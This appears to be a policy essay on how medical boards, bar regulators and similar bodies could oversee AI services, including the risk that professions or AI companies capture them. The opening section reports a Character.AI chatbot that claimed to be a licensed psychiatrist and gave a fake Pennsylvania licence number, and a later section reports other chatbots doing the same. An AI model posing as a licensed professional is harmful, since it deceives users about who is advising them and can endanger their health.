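Pennsylvania has used the law on unlicensed practice against a chatbot company. On 1 May 2026 the state, acting for its Board of Medicine, asked a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. The company runs Character.AI, which has more than 20 million users a month and lets them talk to chatbots that other users have given names and personalities.

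According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description told users they were her patient. He typed that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that it technically could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

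The chatbot claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered with the General Medical Council. It then told the investigator that it was also licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

The state did not need engineers to collect this evidence. Its law also lets the board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was harmed, which makes the case easier to bring than an ordinary claim for damages. A board that suspected a system of giving subtly bad advice would have to prove much more.

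The company told Payne that its users' characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer, told Payne that the case raised a new question because a user had created the character. The court may have to decide how far a company must police what its users create. The disclaimer helps the company, but a general notice is a weak defence when a chatbot, asked directly, insists it has a licence.

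The law firm Dechert reported in a June summary that the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply until the court decided the case. No ruling appears to have been reported since, so the suit has not yet shown that the law on unlicensed practice can stop a chatbot.

The state's case depends heavily on the false claim to be a doctor, so even a win would leave much unsettled. If a service disclosed that it was an AI and then diagnosed depression, the question would be whether software can practise medicine at all under a statute written for people. A court could order Character Technologies to hand over documents during the case, which would give the state more access than a medical board normally has, but only to one company and only while the lawsuit lasted.

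White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA looked for popular companion and role-playing chatbots a month after the lawsuit. Characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Suing the companies one at a time would take years, so the state has to hope that one judgment would persuade the rest to stop.

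### Laws about titles

California has dealt with the false-title problem by statute. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that mislead people about clinical credentials, according to Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog. The state already banned people from using titles such as "doctor" to imply a licence they did not have. The bill extends such bans to companies that develop or deploy AI, covering both their advertising and what their products do. A system also may not imply that a licensed human is providing its advice. The relevant licensing board can act on violations.

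The bill gives California's boards a clear statement that the developer is responsible, a point Pennsylvania's boards had to argue. It also suits their skills, since a board can recognise a misleading title without testing a model. But the bill covers claims about what a system is, not how well it works. A company could comply fully and label its chatbot as AI on every screen, and the chatbot could still give dangerous advice about insulin. The bill also gives boards no right to the company's test data.

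Oregon has a narrower law that bars any "nonhuman entity" from using professional nursing titles. Some legislatures have gone further and banned the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban requires much less expertise from the regulator than a licence does, which may be part of its appeal, but the state learns nothing about whether some of the banned systems would have helped.

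States and private plaintiffs can also enforce these rules. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under consumer protection and privacy law, alleging harm to children. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a private lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of breaking California law through such advice. These cases do not take up board staff's time, but they usually start after someone believes they have been harmed.

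### What telemedicine suggests about learning

Medical boards have had to adapt to new technology before. When doctors began treating patients by telephone and video, boards had to decide where the treatment took place, whether a doctor could prescribe for a patient she had never met in person, and how she could get licensed in many states.

State medical boards decided to treat the patient's location as the place of practice, so a doctor in Ohio who treats a patient in Texas normally needs a Texas licence. This kept each board in control of the care its state's residents received, but a doctor with a national online practice needed dozens of licences.

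The other changes took much longer. In 1996 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) proposed a special licence for practising across state lines, but few states adopted it. In 2014 the FSMB published a model policy that accepted that a doctor and patient could begin their relationship online. Texas's board kept its restrictions until the legislature changed the law in 2017. During the Covid-19 pandemic many states waived licensing rules within weeks, so boards and governors can move quickly in an emergency.

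The main joint arrangement is the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which lets a doctor who qualifies in one member state get licences in the others more quickly. The model text appeared in 2014 and the first licences followed in 2017. North Carolina did not join until 1 January 2026. The compact has about 40 other member states and territories.

Under the compact, each state still issues its own licence, charges its own fee and can discipline the doctor. Member states share disciplinary information and can investigate together. If a doctor's home state revokes her licence, her other compact licences become invalid too. A similar rule would be useful for AI systems that serve patients in many states.

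Telemedicine is good evidence that medical boards can change their rules and cooperate, but weaker evidence that they can learn to examine software. Patients on video calls were still seeing licensed doctors, whose notes and prescriptions the boards could judge as before. Boards mostly had to accept a new way of meeting patients. To oversee an AI practitioner, they would also have to learn to measure errors across thousands of cases.

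The pace of AI deployment is also a problem. Utah's prescription pilot launched publicly less than eleven weeks after the agreement was signed. If boards took as long to build a compact for AI as they did for doctors, the first generation of services would be out of use before most states joined.

### Training and recruitment

Regulators have started to learn about AI, mostly through task forces and meetings. Pennsylvania's Department of State has had an AI task force since February 2026, and the task force's investigation led to the Character.AI case, according to Governor Shapiro's administration. Its staff looked for a kind of offence the department already understood. The Medical Board of California includes "A.I.'s Transformation of Medicine" in a long list of topics its staff have discussed with outside organisations. The FSMB's new workgroup may eventually give boards more systematic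 teaching material.

Regulators may learn more from handling real applications, as the SRA did with Garfield and LawFairy. But only a few people have this knowledge, and the regulator loses it if they resign.

Engineers who can test AI would be hard to keep. The Texas board has some of its highest turnover among investigators, licensing specialists and attorneys, and it blames pay and a lack of promotion prospects. These engineers have better-paid alternatives than any of those staff. The board also warns that unfilled posts have helped it absorb rising costs, so its budget may depend partly on keeping some posts empty.

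Buying expertise from contractors is easier, but a regulator has to know enough to choose a good one and notice bad work. The State Bar of California learned this in February 2025, when its new online bar examination had widespread technical failures. Two months later it disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help write some of the questions. Its *2026 State Bar Adopted Budget* shows the episode still affecting the fund that pays for admissions. This was one project, and other regulators buy software without such trouble. But the State Bar is among the larger professional regulators, and a small board would have fewer people to check a contractor's work.

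### Sharing expertise

Few boards could keep an AI specialist busy, so it makes sense to share expertise. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study that drew on interviews with British regulators. It found that their readiness varied and that they needed more skills and better coordination. It recommended a common hub where regulators could share knowledge, training and other resources.

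In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills and tools. Britain has about 90 regulators, so an equal split would have given each about £110,000, perhaps enough to employ one good engineer for a year. That May a parliamentary committee called the sum clearly insufficient. In January 2025 Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who wrote the government's AI action plan, was still urging ministers to fund regulators' AI capabilities, some of which he thought needed urgent attention.

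The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has lasted longer. The regulators for competition, data protection and communications founded it in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. Its members do joint research and compare their approaches to AI. In April 2024 they began a year-long pilot of an advice service for companies with products regulated by more than one member.

The forum works partly because its members are large and already employ technologists, so each has something to contribute. The SRA, the GMC and the FRC are not members, but they could learn from its work on auditing algorithms. They would have to supply their own knowledge of what makes a witness statement misleading or a prescription unsafe, because none of the forum's four members has it.

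American medical boards have a closer model in their own licensing examination. The FSMB and the National Board of Medical Examiners run the United States Medical Licensing Examination for the whole country, and each state decides how to use the results. In 2024–25 California issued 4,828 of its 6,640 new physician licences based on that examination or its predecessor. Using an examination written by others is not generally seen as giving up state control of medicine.

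A national federation could do the same for AI systems by hiring a few engineers, collecting test cases from boards and publishing the results for each version of a product. If marking a test cost $100,000, each of the 50 states would pay $2,000, which even a poor board could afford. Accountancy could do something similar because its state boards already share an examination and a national association. Courts and bar regulators would find it harder to agree on what counts as a good answer because the law differs between states, but some tests, such as whether a system invents cases, would work everywhere.

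Regulators can share expertise, but each must still decide what is acceptable and answer to its state's residents for that decision. Suppose a test found that a system renewed prescriptions wrongly in one case out of 500. A state with few doctors might accept that rate because its patients would otherwise go without their medicine, while a state with plenty of doctors might not.

A federation also could not make a company submit its software for testing. Companies might volunteer if insurers or hospitals asked for the results, but those with the worst products would be the least likely to do so. To make testing compulsory, legislatures would have to require it before a company could offer its service. They would also have to give boards the power to act on the results.

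## Capture by the profession and by AI companies

If a legislature let medical boards or bar regulators decide which AI services may operate, professionals would have a say over their own competitors. Boards have sometimes used similar powers badly. Regulatory capture could also happen if a regulator came to see AI the same way as the companies that build it or the large firms that use it.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

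Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 nondentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. Few of the complaints warned of harm to customers, and most were mainly about the low prices, according to the Supreme Court's opinions in the case that followed.

Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the board's eight seats. Most people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from teeth whitening. A dentist ran the investigation, and the board's chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle". From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, although state law did not say that whitening was dentistry. The board also suggested that shopping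 malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering whitening in the state.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a competition case against North Carolina's dental board in 2010. It found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade, and rejected the board's safety argument because there was plenty of evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board argued that, as a state agency, it was exempt from federal competition law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy to restrict competition and the state actively supervises how it does so.

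Supervision counts as active only if someone outside the market reviews the substance of the board's decision as well as the procedure. The supervisor must be able to veto or change the decision, and must actually use the power to review. Later guidance from FTC staff, attached to *Agenda Item 20* (2016) of a Californian licensing board's meeting, suggests that a supervisor should gather the relevant information, judge the merits and give written reasons.

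Boards can still act against unlicensed practice after the ruling, but a board that acts without supervision can face a competition lawsuit. A medical board run by practising doctors would take that risk if it sent warning letters to an AI company on its own authority. Utah's board probably would not, since it can only advise the state. Pennsylvania took a safer approach with Character.AI by asking a court to decide.

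In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that states had good reason to put practitioners on these boards. He wrote that a dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. He also pointed out that regulators can be captured in many ways, and that the Court's test depends only on who sits on the board. An AI regulator with no doctors on it would pass that test even if it did whatever AI companies wanted.

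### What licensing boards do with their power

The dental board's membership was typical. Rebecca Haw Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) reviewed the statutes that created 1,790 state licensing boards and found that 85% of the boards must have a majority of practising licence holders. Licence holders have more control in practice, because some boards do not let lay members vote and others leave lay seats vacant. *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a study of 17 occupations by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing rules, found that 23 states in effect let a trade association nominate members of at least one board.

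*The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth's book based on hundreds of hours of interviews, argues that boards shield insiders from competition, overlook unethical conduct and lack the resources to investigate. Boards can also be lenient with serious offenders. In July 2019, Tennessee's medical board reinstated a doctor who had pleaded guilty to two federal felonies after selling prescriptions for cash. He had committed the offences while on probation with the same board.

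In Tennessee, 56% of the medical board's 264 public disciplinary cases from 2016 to 2020 ended with the doctor leaving practice, at least temporarily. In Britain, where medical tribunal panels usually have a majority of non-doctors, 88% of the tribunal's 218 cases in 2019 and 2020 ended that way. Part of the gap is probably because the General Medical Council settles milder cases before they reach the tribunal. But American boards also handle many milder cases privately, and the gap remains for sexual misconduct cases alone, at 67% in Tennessee and 95% in Britain.

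Allensworth cites a 2006 estimate by the economist Morris Kleiner that licensing costs American consumers $116–139 billion a year. The estimate is based on how much more people earn because they hold a licence. It measures money that moves from customers to licence holders and leaves out any improvement in the service.

Research on nurse practitioners, who have less training than doctors but do some of the same work, comes closer to the choice that AI presents. In 2016 Kleiner and three colleagues reported that stricter state limits on what these nurses could prescribe raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%. They found no improvement in infant mortality or malpractice premiums, though both are crude measures of check-up quality.

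Other evidence favours doctors. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where chance partly determined whether a doctor or a nurse practitioner treated a patient. Patients seen by nurse practitioners had about 20% more preventable hospital stays within 30 days. Licensing can also save lives when unlicensed practitioners have little training. Economists who studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940 found that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by 7–8%.

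A profession that tries to keep others out may be protecting its prices, its patients or both, depending on the task. Renewing a stable prescription is more like a check-up for a healthy child than like emergency care. AI companies therefore have a reasonable argument for starting with simple work, and boards have one for resisting when the companies move on to harder work.

### Legal software and lay advice

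Bar regulators have already fought over software. LegalZoom's website produces legal documents from customers' answers to questions. The ABA Journal reported that North Carolina's State Bar cleared the company to operate in 2003 but fought it from 2008. The dental ruling changed the dispute, according to Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*. It was unclear whether the ruling applied to bar regulators, but LegalZoom sued for $10.5 million under competition law. The two sides settled in October 2015. People also sued medical and veterinary boards after the ruling, according to National Law Review's *LegalZoom and North Carolina Bar Settle Antitrust Dispute* (2015).

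*LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (North Carolina Business Court, 2015) records the settlement, under which software of this kind is not the practice of law if the company meets certain conditions. LegalZoom had to tell customers that its blank documents could not replace a lawyer's advice, and North Carolina lawyers had to vet those documents. The legislature then unanimously passed a bill with similar terms. ABA Journal's *Online interactive legal documents would be legal in North Carolina* reports that the bill also barred providers from disclaiming liability or limiting the damages a customer could recover.

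These conditions protect customers better than a dispute over whether the website should exist, and the State Bar could have proposed them in 2008. They would be harder to apply to generative AI, because a lawyer's single check of a blank lease covers every customer who uses it, while a chatbot writes a new document each time.

A New York case gives more support to the rules on unauthorised practice. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection lawsuits. State law forbids this, and Upsolve argued that the ban violated its right to free speech. A federal judge first sided with Upsolve, but an appeal court told the trial court to apply a less demanding test. Another judge upheld the ban under that test in March 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) sets out. The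 Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal later that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026).

The judge accepted that New York could have required less training than a law degree, but held that the choice belonged to the state. He also stressed that the law restricts little. Upsolve may publish its whole training guide, including advice on when to raise each defence, but it may not tell a particular person what to do about her own case, because people are most likely to rely on bad advice of that kind.

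The ban had supporters besides lawyers guarding their fees. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* lists legal aid organisations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups among the state's supporters on appeal. Legal aid organisations don't charge poor clients, so income seems an unlikely motive for them. Libertarian groups and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, supported Upsolve.

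Under the judge's distinction, most legal chatbots would break the law, since they answer questions about the user's own case. An Illinois court may soon decide whether the law applies to software at all. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a woman who had settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it, and she allegedly turned to ChatGPT. The insurer is now suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence. If the insurer wins, companies could sue the makers of software that helps people bring claims against them, using a rule meant to protect clients.

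### A promise not to prosecute

Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, suggest that regulators publish the circumstances in which they will not act against a legal tool for unauthorised practice. This would let AI legal services operate without waiting for legislatures or courts to change the rules. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, produced the proposal with Duke University's Center on Law & Tech, and more than 250 people took part. Colorado adopted the first general policy of this kind in September 2025, which the ABA Journal describes as giving low priority to cases against developers of legal-help technology.

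Bednarz and colleagues argue that rules on unauthorised practice protect the public, but also shield lawyers from competition and, because they are vague, deter people who might build useful services. As evidence that the rules shield lawyers, they cite research on American motoring clubs, which handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for ordinary drivers until bar associations drove them out of the business during the Depression. The researchers found no documented harm to the clubs' customers. Lawyers still start many of the disputes by reporting non-lawyers, much as dentists did in North Carolina.

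The case for tolerating AI legal help is largely that many people would otherwise have no help at all. In more than three-quarters of civil cases in state courts, at least one side has no lawyer. A chatbot that is worse than a good lawyer may still be better than nothing, though a confident wrong answer can leave someone worse off than no answer would. Bednarz and colleagues mention a family law chatbot that was only 60% accurate, which was too unreliable to deploy.

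They want every policy to require clear notice that a tool isn't an attorney, openness about privacy, informed consent and limits on higher-risk work. Such a policy is weaker than a licence. A company can't use it as a defence if a customer sues, and a new regulator can withdraw it. In states where unauthorised practice is also a crime, prosecutors would have to agree to it too.

The proposal also creates a gap in oversight, because a company that fits the description can start work without applying or reporting any results. This makes the policy cheap to run but leaves the regulator dependent on complaints and outside research. Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call the policies a bridge to lasting reform. They also admit that the policies would benefit technology companies as well as consumers. A state that adopted one to escape capture by lawyers could be unable to tell which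 AI services were failing their customers.

The National Center for State Courts offers regulators stronger options, including regulatory sandboxes and rules that permit vetted tools. It also suggests defining unauthorised practice much more narrowly, which would let companies help people outside the courtroom as long as they did not pose as lawyers.

### When a board opposes AI

A medical board that objects to an AI service may be protecting its members' income. Few regulators have a more direct conflict of interest, and it can affect members who aren't cynical. The Supreme Court wrote that professional ethics can mix with commercial motives in ways that even market participants find hard to see.

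The board may also know something that others don't. The people who understand a kind of work best usually earn their living from it, so dismissing every objection from an interested party would mean dismissing most expert objections. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards were interested parties when their concerns led the state to propose removing flecainide from Doctronic's list, but they appear to have been right.

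A board's behavior is a better guide to its motives than its membership. One sign is whether it holds software to the standard it applies to its own licensees. A board that would stop an AI system from renewing drugs without recent test results, but has never disciplined a doctor for doing the same, is probably protecting doctors. Another sign is whether the board names evidence that would change its mind. The dental board did badly on both counts, since it acted on complaints about price and did not ask how often whitening hurt anyone. Utah's board did better because it objected to a specific clinical danger and asked for a suspension pending discussion, though it compared the software with a careful doctor rather than an ordinary one.

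### Mandates to promote AI

Some regulators have a legal duty to encourage what they oversee. The purposes of the Utah law that set up the AI office's pilot programme include encouraging AI development in the state as well as studying the risks. Since 2017, many British regulators have had to consider economic growth when they use their powers, and in 2024 ministers extended this duty to the energy, water and communications regulators.

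There is a good argument for such duties. Newspapers report on patients harmed by a new product, but seldom on patients who went without it because approval took three years. A regulator that hears only about the first kind of mistake will tend to be too cautious, and a duty to consider growth gives it a reason to consider the second kind as well.

But a regulator that must promote an industry will find it hard to say that one of its products has failed. The conflict is sharpest in a pilot, because the office that chose the company also judges the results. A duty to consider patients who lack care would correct the same excess of caution without giving the regulator a stake in any industry. The regulator could also show more easily that it had met this duty, since a service that nobody needed would not count as a success however many people it employed.

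### Dependence on the firms that use AI

Large firms can influence a regulator by knowing more than it does. The FRC's 2025 review of automated audit tools relied on documents and explanations from Britain's six largest audit firms. The FRC had little choice, because few other firms have comparable tools. But a regulator that learns what good practice looks like from the largest firms may write guidance that only they can follow. A small firm that cannot afford a central team to certify software might then avoid AI or buy whatever the large firms sell. I know of no evidence that this has happened yet, and the FRC lets firms rely on outside assurance partly to prevent it.

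The FRC also cannot easily bar one of the largest audit firms, because only a handful can audit Britain's biggest companies. If faulty software damaged hundreds of audits at one of them, the FRC could fine the firm and demand repairs, but barring it would leave many companies without an auditor.

Staff who change jobs can take influence and information with them. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the American securities regulator, partly because it had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of that information came from PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired. Such moves would be more tempting in AI, because companies would pay far more than a regulator for the few people who can test a model well.

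### Influence over AI policy

Researchers began to study capture by AI companies when there was still little AI regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American policy for general-purpose AI for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Asked how companies exert influence, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting policymakers to discuss some issues and neglect others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics.

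These interviews record what informed people believe. They cannot show how often the companies succeeded, and the interviewees were discussing national policy, not medical boards or bar regulators. Still, the findings suggest that professional regulators should watch for companies helping to decide which risks get measured, since that might work better for a company than asking for lenient treatment. Doctronic, for example, proposed its own benchmarks to Utah.

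The companies have since become more open about politics. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation and has more than $100 million to spend on American elections. The industry is divided on regulation, however, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how companies interfere with regulation and how governments go along with it, and concludes that the companies' influence threatens the rule of law. This is a stronger claim than that of Wei and colleagues, and it covers far more than the professions.

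AI companies have had less reason to court professional regulators because these regulators have little power over them. They would have more reason if a medical board could refuse a licence to a service with a million patients. The board's members serve part-time, its staff already struggle with complaints about doctors, and a large company could send more lawyers and engineers to one hearing than the board employs.

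### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Against capture by the profession | Against capture by AI companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay members | Useful if they can outvote professionals | Limited without independent technical advice | They may defer to whoever seems expert |
| Separate oversight body | Strong if it can overturn decisions | Strong only if it has no duty to promote AI | It usually acts late |
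| Published reasons and data | Shows whether software faces a double standard | Lets outsiders check the evidence for an approval | Someone chooses what to publish |
| Limits on moving between regulator and industry | Little use, since board members stay in practice | Reduces the reward for leniency | Makes scarce experts harder to hire |

The evidence on lay members is disappointing but inconclusive. In a 2010 paper on American medical boards between 1993 and 2003, Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen found that public oversight did not seem to affect how often boards disciplined doctors. Boards with more staff, and those organisationally independent of state government, disciplined doctors more often. But physicians dominated nearly every board in that period, so the study could not show what a lay majority would do. Britain's medical tribunal suggests that a lay majority can be strict when its members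 have training, pay and detailed guidance. Those conditions would matter even more for AI, because a lay member can't rely on common sense to judge a test of 3,000 cases.

In England, the Legal Services Board supervises the legal regulators. Parliament created it in 2007, and its chair and most of its members must be non-lawyers. In October 2024 it published an independent review, which found that the SRA had not acted adequately over Axiom Ince, a law firm from which more than £60 million of clients' money had disappeared. The SRA's failure was one of competence rather than favouritism, and the review came too late for the clients, but few American bar regulators face an outside body that could commission such a review. The board could also ask the SRA how it decides which AI firms to authorise. A levy on the profession's regulators funds the board, so it is not wholly separate from the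 profession.

A regulator can counter both kinds of capture at little cost by publishing its reasons for approving or refusing an AI service, the results of every test, and the error rate of human professionals doing the same work. Without the human error rate, a medical board could reject software for mistakes that doctors make more often, and a technology office could approve it because it beat an unusually weak comparison. Companies will say that some of this information is commercially secret, but a regulator can keep the software itself confidential and still publish how often it was wrong.

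Rules on officials leaving for industry mostly restrict lobbying. American law stops senior federal officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more, but it lets them take jobs in the industry. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer less than three months after stepping down as head of the FDA in 2019. A ban on such jobs would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but engineers who could earn more elsewhere might then refuse to work for the regulator. A narrower rule would bar people only from working for companies whose products they had assessed.

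### Would a specialist regulator be safer?

A specialist technology regulator would have no members who lose income when software replaces a doctor or a lawyer, so it would be safer from the kind of capture that affected North Carolina's dental board. It would be more exposed to AI companies, which would supply most of its evidence, probably some of its income, and the best jobs for its staff when they leave. The FDA has all three problems with the makers of drugs and devices, but it oversees thousands of companies, many of them rivals. An AI regulator might lack that advantage. If most AI services run on models from a few developers, the companies would all give the regulator much the same evidence.

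The Cicero Institute's model bill would put only one physician on its new regulator's eleven-member board, so the regulator could lean towards AI from the start. Joe Lonsdale, who founded the institute, is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in health technology. That doesn't make the bill wrong, just as belonging to a profession doesn't make someone wrong about it, but legislators should be as suspicious of investors' interests as of the profession's.

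Political pressure can also reach a specialist regulator through appointments. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, while it was pressing regulators to do more for growth. An independent panel at the authority was then investigating cloud computing, a market that Amazon leads, and in July it recommended that the authority consider tighter regulation of Amazon and Microsoft. Separating those who decide a case from those whom ministers appoint seems to have worked.

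Capture would be harder if a medical board wrote the test cases and a technology regulator ran them. Doctors who wanted to keep software out would have to defend their standard against published results, and a company that won over the technology regulator would still have to meet a standard it did not write. The two bodies would sometimes disagree, so a statute would have to specify who decides and how soon. Otherwise, either body could block a useful service by doing nothing, or each could assume the other was monitoring the service.
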